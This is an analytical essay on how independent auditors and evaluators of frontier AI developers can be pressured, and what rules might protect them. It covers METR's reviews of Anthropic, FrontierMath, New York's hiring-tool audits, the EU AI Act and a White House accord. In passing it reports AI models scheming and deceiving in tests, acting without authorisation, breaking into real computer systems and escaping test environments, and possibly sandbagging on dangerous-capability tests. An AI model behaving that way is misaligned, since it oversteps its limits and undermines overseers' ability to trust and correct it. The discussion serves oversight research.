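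Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, it would equal about 1.4% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a client that is small for the whole firm can be vital to the people who serve it, as Enron was at Arthur Andersen. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic, probably has far more at stake than its parent.

### When access works like a fee

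An unpaid evaluator can also have a positive G, the gain from pleasing the client in the model G > p × L. Let V be the value to the evaluator of continued access to a developer's models, r₁ the chance of keeping that access after a mild report and r₂ the chance after a harsh one. Then

G = V × (r₁ − r₂).

Suppose an evaluator values access at $4 million because it brings donors, staff and attention that the evaluator couldn't get otherwise. If a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% (r₁) to 70% (r₂), the evaluator's expected gain from softening the report (G) is $800,000, even though the developer pays no fee. The evaluator has this incentive whenever it believes a harsh report makes renewal less likely, even if the developer never makes a threat.

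Donations can create the opposite incentive. If a frank report earns the evaluator D in extra support, G becomes V × (r₁ − r₂) − D, and the evaluator gains from being frank when D is larger than V × (r₁ − r₂). An evaluator that depends on donations therefore has a reason to be frank that TÜV SÜD lacked at Brumadinho. But donors may also judge an evaluator by how much access it has, which raises V.

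*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants would call this a familiarity threat, and Gyges thinks their rules would probably require METR to withdraw. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. The argument about social ties is weaker, since few people understand these models without having worked near those who build them, and METR has published harsh judgements despite these ties.

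### Short tests, late access and controlled texts

Developers have limited outside evaluators in three publicly documented ways, one of which is the time they allow for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. Some dangers take time to find, even though newer tools can speed up testing.

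Google gave AISI access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public in March 2025, so AISI could still look for dangers but could no longer influence the decision to release. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing.

The third limit is the developer's control over what evaluators publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, but a right of approval covers the evaluator's opinions as well as the developer's secrets.

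None of these cases shows a developer punishing an evaluator for criticism. Competition to release models quickly would explain the short tests and late access just as well. But an evaluator that wants more than a week to test the next model has to ask the same developer for the extra time.

### METR's October 2026 review

On 20 October 2026 METR published its opinion of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company issued in August and which deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a system it calls "Model 2". It rests on several claims:

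- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could do little serious harm unnoticed.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely.
- If a model did behave dangerously, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

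*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They did not have the broader access that Anthropic announced for METR that month. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it, but it redacted nothing. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their method but did not change their conclusions.

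METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards. Developers are trying to increase capabilities, so the reason METR found most convincing is the one most likely to stop holding. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

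The unredacted version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and METR was able to say so publicly without revealing the examples. At Fundão and B1, by contrast, the outside engineers' doubts had stayed private.

### More access and more redactions

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic changed METR's terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It also required evaluators to be independent, saying they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic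 gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

On 5 November, METR published two pieces of work based on deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy calls for more concern.

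The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR had to list in general terms what it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

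| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Information from Anthropic, METR's knowledge of earlier models and a few tests | Could review and edit; METR approved the result | Not disclosed |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| AI research assessment, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

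METR learned more in November, but its readers could check less of the reasoning. The two are connected because an evaluator with an employee's access bases its conclusions on material that competitors would like to have, while one who has seen only a company's finished argument has little confidential information to reveal.

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. A Canadian proposal, summarised by the AI Security Institute, calls for maximum transparency about an evaluation's aims and methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Anthropic gave a different reason for its November redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may also be a safety reason, if faster competition is dangerous, but a company would want to remove the same information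 to protect its trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Giving outside evaluators deeper access can improve a developer's own checks, because preparing records for them can reveal incidents the developer missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic found a fourth case only while gathering transcripts for METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

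### How far the October review generalises

METR has criticised Anthropic more than once. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on an employee survey that METR considered too small and too vague, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

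Anthropic prepared changes to the February report in response, and METR reviewed the revised version too. METR published both reviews and directed readers to the original, so the corrections did not hide the first version's faults. This is better than what the SEC alleges about B1, that Vale had an auditor delete a recommendation before anyone else saw it.

These reviews show that an unpaid evaluator can publish serious criticism of a cooperative developer, even one that holds a veto. They are weaker evidence about harder cases, because in all the critical reviews described here, METR agreed that the risk was low and Anthropic did not have to withdraw a product. An evaluator that concluded a model was too dangerous to use would put far more of the developer's money at risk.

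In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card when it released a later version that it considered much improved. This was less damaging to Anthropic than publishing the same advice about the final model would have been.

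The veto also makes the published reviews unrepresentative. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them harsh, and developers block two of the harsh ones. The public sees eight reviews, two of them harsh, so the harsh share falls from 40% to 25%. Outsiders cannot calculate the true share without knowing how many reviews the developers blocked. METR's statement that Anthropic removed nothing in October is therefore valuable, but it covers only one review.

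Anthropic also chose to invite the criticism. A developer that expects a bad result can give an evaluator less access or none, and evaluators have no power to demand it. Joint exercises reduce this problem slightly, because a company that stays away is more conspicuous when several competitors take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act without authorisation.

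Government evaluators are in a somewhat stronger position because AI companies can cut off their access but not their budgets. AISI publicly reported that an AI agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic acknowledged the incident. However, government evaluators are vulnerable to political pressure. A government that wants to attract AI companies, or fears falling behind another country, may not want its institute to embarrass those companies, and the cuts at the PCAOB show how quickly a change of leadership can weaken oversight.

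### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Evaluators also build the tests that developers use to advertise their models, and funding from a developer can create a conflict of interest before anyone runs a test. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original and extremely difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had funded the work.

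Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch later explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, though it had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train its models on them.

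No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company could benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by using them to decide which version of a model to develop further. The funding was a conflict of interest whether or not OpenAI misused the problems, because Epoch had to vouch for a test whose results mattered greatly to its sponsor.

Epoch set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. If a model does much better on the other problems than on these, it may have benefited from exposure to the answers. So small a set can reveal only large differences. With a true success rate of 25% on both, a score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, calculated as

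√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06.

A model could score 35% on one set of problems and 25% on the other by chance. The held-back problems are therefore good for detecting a model that has memorised the answers, but not for detecting a modest advantage.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The gap does not prove that OpenAI's first result was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power per problem, and a somewhat different set of problems. Still, the difference shows why a second measurement by someone else is useful, as the backchecks in Gujarat did.

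Epoch afterwards published who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell contributors about funding and access from the start. For a later, harder set of problems, also funded by OpenAI, it kept both the questions and answers for 20 problems to itself. These changes addressed secrecy and access but did not change who funded the work.

### Common terms for evaluators

When evaluators negotiate separately, a developer can reject one that insists on three weeks of testing and the right to publish, and choose another that accepts one week and a veto over publication. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems, responded with AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It covers the evaluator's independence, its access to models and information, and what it discloses about the arrangement.

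A shared minimum standard lets an evaluator refuse poor terms without appearing to distrust one developer. It also gives readers a list of things to check. METR's September summary, for example, disclosed that the work was unpaid, that Anthropic could edit the text, and how long METR had access. But a voluntary standard works only if evaluators are willing to refuse poor terms, and those who refuse lose the access their work depends on. A developer can still hire an evaluator who has not adopted the standard.

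Good terms would also leave open what evaluators should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could verify. Governments are working on the measurement problem through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) and has ten members, including Britain and the United States.

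In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its work has since moved closer to auditing, but Anthropic still writes the thresholds METR judges it against, and had revised its threshold for automated research by the time of the August report. Brazilian auditors could likewise choose their own threshold for undrained strength until the mining regulator set a minimum. A regulator would first have to know what minimum to set before it could do the same for AI models.

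## AI audits required by law or promised by companies

Since 2023, New York City has required outside audits of AI software that screens job applicants. The European Union (EU) asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. These arrangements differ in subject and legal force, but in all three, companies normally choose their own auditors.

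| | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act and its code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The six companies that signed |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | The developer, though the European Commission can also appoint experts | The company |
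| What independence means | No part in making or using the tool, and no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor | Evaluators must be external and qualified; the Commission's experts must be independent of AI developers | Not defined |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The Commission's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | A committee of the company's board |
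| What follows a bad result | Publication only | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or fine the developer | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

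The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, including combinations such as Black women. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies.

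The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

This definition deals well with the self-review threat, because a firm that built a tool cannot audit it. It does much less about self-interest, because neither the audit fee nor the prospect of next year's contract disqualifies an auditor. TÜV SÜD might have qualified as independent of Vale under a similar definition, because it had not built B1 and was not Vale's employee. Its main conflict came from its other contracts with Vale, and a contract with a company is not usually described as a financial interest in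 it.

Employers can also rely on audits that vendors arrange, which may pool data from several employers. Sharing an audit saves money when many companies use the same software. But a tool can look fair in the pooled figures and still disadvantage women at one employer with unusual applicants or settings.

### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had posted the required documents. Eighteen (4.6%) had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools.

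The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score or recommendation replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other information can decide that the law does not apply, and need not explain that decision. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

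Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers could also avoid publishing bad results by concluding that their tools were exempt. An employer could even decide this after commissioning an audit and seeing a ratio of 0.6. The published audits are therefore unrepresentative in the same way as reviews of AI models when developers can veto publication.

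Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the new audit market for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They also concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Sixteen interviews are too few to measure how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few employers posted audits.

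In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, so they have little basis to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% did not reach the right place.

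The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some might have been lawful, since the rules allow so much discretion. But if all 17 were violations, the department had detected only about 6% of the violations at the companies it checked.

The fines can add up because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost about $546,500. In the model G > p × L, the deterrent was weak because p, the chance of being fined, was low. An employer with a 1% chance of the maximum fine would have an expected loss of about $5,500, which could easily be less than the cost and embarrassment of an audit.

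### Outside evaluators under the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, test them against deliberate attack and reduce the risks they find, but the Act allows them to do the testing themselves.

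The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators.

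Under that chapter, both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must test a model. The external evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and the developer must give them enough access, information and time. The developer finds and appoints them. The code does not create a common fund to pay them or a public body to assign them.

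A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk concerned, as a model that has already gone through the process. It may also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

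The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but it gives developers a reason to search badly. A developer could offer only a week of testing and demand a veto over publication, then report that nobody suitable had accepted. Developers could make this claim more easily if evaluators insist on the terms in AEF-1. The Commission would have to examine the terms offered as well as how long the developer searched.

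The Commission at least gets material it can use for this. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model's risks, including any available findings from the outside evaluators or a justification for having none. New York's employers, by contrast, do not have to tell the city why they have published no audit. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because the code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risks.

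Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. It can do so to check compliance when a developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts for the work and require access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

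This power resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, because someone other than the developer chooses and pays the people who repeat the tests. But Gujarat's auditors knew that colleges would repeat 20% of their readings. The AI Act doesn't set a rate for repeat tests, so p depends on how often the Commission decides to use the power.

The EU requires less outside scrutiny of hiring software than New York City does. The EU AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but once the rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will generally be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body.

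### California and New York State

Neither California's nor New York State's law on frontier models, as enacted in 2025, requires an outside audit. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large developers publish a safety framework and describe how much third parties took part in assessing their models. A developer that used no third parties can comply by saying so. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it.

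New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Both laws penalise false statements, which can deter a developer from reporting an evaluation it never ran, but neither ensures that an evaluation takes place. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures have focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions, while Congress is at an impasse over AI rules.

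### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord concerns AI in general, and its name uses "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). The government's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

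The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its main commitment is to four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
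- An internal team: the company gives a team the authority to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator: an independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- A board committee: independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

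The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards as their models improve. The clause about break-ins came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments, Mascellino writes.

The second layer addresses a real weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident. A team with enough authority might have forced a response, but its members would still have been OpenAI employees under the same pressure to release models quickly.

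### Deadlines without a finishing date

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on deadlines for five steps. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
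| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

These pledges are still voluntary, and none specifies when the auditors must finish, so a board committee that meets in January may have nothing from the auditor to discuss. The January meeting is also only an aim, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

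The schedule is also awkward because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could usefully spend that month criticising the proposed standards. But the company could also discuss its standards with several candidates and hire the one that seemed most satisfied with them. This would be a form of auditor shopping that would produce no rejected report.

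### What the accord leaves open

"Operating as intended" is a weak test because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch models that attempt cyberattacks, and sets a target of catching half of the attempts. If the monitor catches half, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether half is enough. TÜV SÜD likewise judged B1 against a minimum that TÜV SÜD had chosen. Shared standards could solve this problem, but the companies would write them.

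Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. The accord does not forbid this, even though the arrangement is a clear case of the self-review threat and New York City forbids the equivalent for hiring tools.

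The accord sends the auditor's findings to the board committee and includes no commitment to publish them. Directors can be a useful audience, and American law already makes a similar committee responsible for hiring a listed company's financial auditor. But the accord only says that the committee oversees the AI auditor, not that it must appoint it, so management could still choose the auditor. Independence from management is also harder to secure when one person controls the company. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

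If an audit goes badly, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. Duball reports that the accord does not require a company to delay a release or notify a regulator, and that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Asked about models that do harm, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving consumers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

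### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Desai discloses being the chief executive of Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects good auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

Both firms would probably gain from the rules they want. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would exclude some of their cheaper rivals, and a general expectation of proper audits would bring them customers. Their argument is still sound. In Gujarat, plants could buy pollution reports for less than the measurements cost, a price no honest auditor could match. Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers, which is less obviously in Schellman's interest.

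Desai proposes minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on audit quality. These remedies would make a bad audit easier to recognise, but none would change who selects and pays the auditor, which is the source of both the conflict of interest and audit firms' income. Disclosure does not remove that conflict, as Arthur Andersen's published fees from Enron showed.

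### The case for starting with promises

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and not the last thing the companies will do. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. The argument for starting with commitments has some force because Congress has not agreed on a law and the methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled. A statute written now could fix a poor test in place for years. The companies are also due to hire their auditors about three months after signing, whereas New York City took more than a year and a half to begin enforcing Local Law 144.

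Trump offered a different argument, that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The models are complex, but that is a reason to give evaluators more time and access. His argument is also hard to reconcile with an accord whose third layer depends on outsiders being able to examine the models.

Critics doubt that promises can be effective when companies face commercial pressure. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In New York, employers largely ignored or avoided even a legal duty when few people checked, which supports the doubts about promises but also shows that passing a law is not enough.

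Compliance with the accord is easier to check than compliance with the hiring law because the accord has only six signatories, all well-known companies. Anyone can ask them on 1 January whether they have hired an auditor, whereas nobody knows how many New York employers should have published an audit. Public attention will be much less effective at establishing whether the auditors are any good.

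A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force once a company repeats it to investors. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products in a prospectus for a share sale, according to Duball. The SEC sued Vale over what the company had told investors about its dam certificates. A listed AI company could face a similar case if it claimed to have independent audits that it knew were meaningless. But investors would usually have to learn about the deception first, and the accord leaves the audit reports inside the company.

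The December announcement, as The Jerusalem Post reported it, did not name any auditors. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic could perhaps meet the year-end deadline with its existing Accenture or METR arrangement.

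## How AI audits could resist developers' pressure

An AI developer can pressure its auditors in most of the ways that Vale could pressure the auditors of its B1 dam, including by choosing the auditor, offering it other work and controlling the evidence. Researchers have proposed protections against nearly all of these, and some of the protections have worked in other industries. But AI models differ from dams in ways that affect how well those protections would work for AI audits.

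### How auditing a model differs from auditing a dam

Engineers who disagreed about B1 at least shared a reference point, the usual minimum of 1.3, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They add that developers' own safety policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. A developer that dislikes a result can therefore dispute the test, the pass mark and what the result means.

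Qualified auditors are also scarce. In January 2026, the same researchers estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on testing frontier AI for safety at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. But there are also few developers to audit, which may offset any leverage that scarcity gives evaluators. If an auditor earned all its income in equal shares from six developers, each would account for 16.7%, above the 15% at which ACCA's rules begin to require safeguards.

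Auditors can't learn much from past practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems that combine several AI components, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals.

A developer can alter a model, its filters or its tools overnight, whereas a dam changes over months. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Rapid change also makes it easy for a developer to answer criticism by saying that the auditor tested an old version.

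A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The result can then be wrong even if nobody has pressured the auditor. Developers can also use this possibility to explain away bad behaviour as a reaction to an artificial situation.

All these differences make it easier for a developer to pressure its auditors, and so does the developer's control of the evidence. A regulator can send its own drilling crew to a dam, but an unreleased model, its training records and the staff messages about it exist only on computers that the developer controls.

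Re-testing a model is much easier than re-testing a dam or a factory. The developer can keep an exact copy of the version the auditor examined, and a second team can repeat the test months later. Repeating it doesn't damage the model, whereas drilling into the B1 dam in June 2018 fractured the tailings. The saved copy also stays the same, while pollution in Gujarat could change between the audit and the backcheck. The model's answers still vary by chance, so the second team has to run enough trials. Auditors can also compare statistical "fingerprints" of the audited and released models to find out whether the developer has switched them. But the second team needs access too, and unless a rule requires it, the developer decides whether to grant it.

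### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on how much of the developer's evidence the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
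|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, logs and interviews; the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
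| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently selected teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

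The researchers call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depended on large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Neither of these levels can reliably catch a developer that lies. An AAL-2 auditor might notice that a company had departed from its written policy, but could miss a serious incident that the company recorded internally but reported as harmless, as Vale did with the seepage at B1.

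The levels would also make audit reports harder to misread. An auditor can assess one system correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, for instance by testing a well-guarded public chatbot while staff use a riskier version internally. A developer that sets the scope can steer an auditor towards its safest product. If auditors have to state the level and scope in their reports, readers can at least see how little a favourable result covers.

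Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would gain from more auditing. One works for UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. But the independence rules they propose would also restrict their own employers.

### Who chooses the auditor

The most direct protection is for a regulator or another third party to assign the auditor. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where false reports of compliance fell by about 80% under a package of reforms that included random assignment of auditors. Most AI rules have not followed this example. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), but the developer hires the auditor.

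Random assignment works best when any auditor on the list can do the job, but AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a draw from the whole list could pick an auditor without the relevant expertise. If the draw is limited to specialists and only three firms can assess biological risks, a developer audited every year will be assigned each one about once every three years and has reason to stay on good terms with all three.

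An audit system could assign only the lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire the specialists. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to coordinate subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. The developer would need a right to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, such as one that also works for a competitor. The developer should have to give a reason for each objection and should get only a limited number, or it could reject auditors until it got the one it wanted.

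### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several sources that could pay for audits instead of the developer: insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes industries, and a levy on the whole AI industry. They recommend none of them, because they found little evidence on how well such models work and think it is unclear which would be best for frontier AI. They call for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026.

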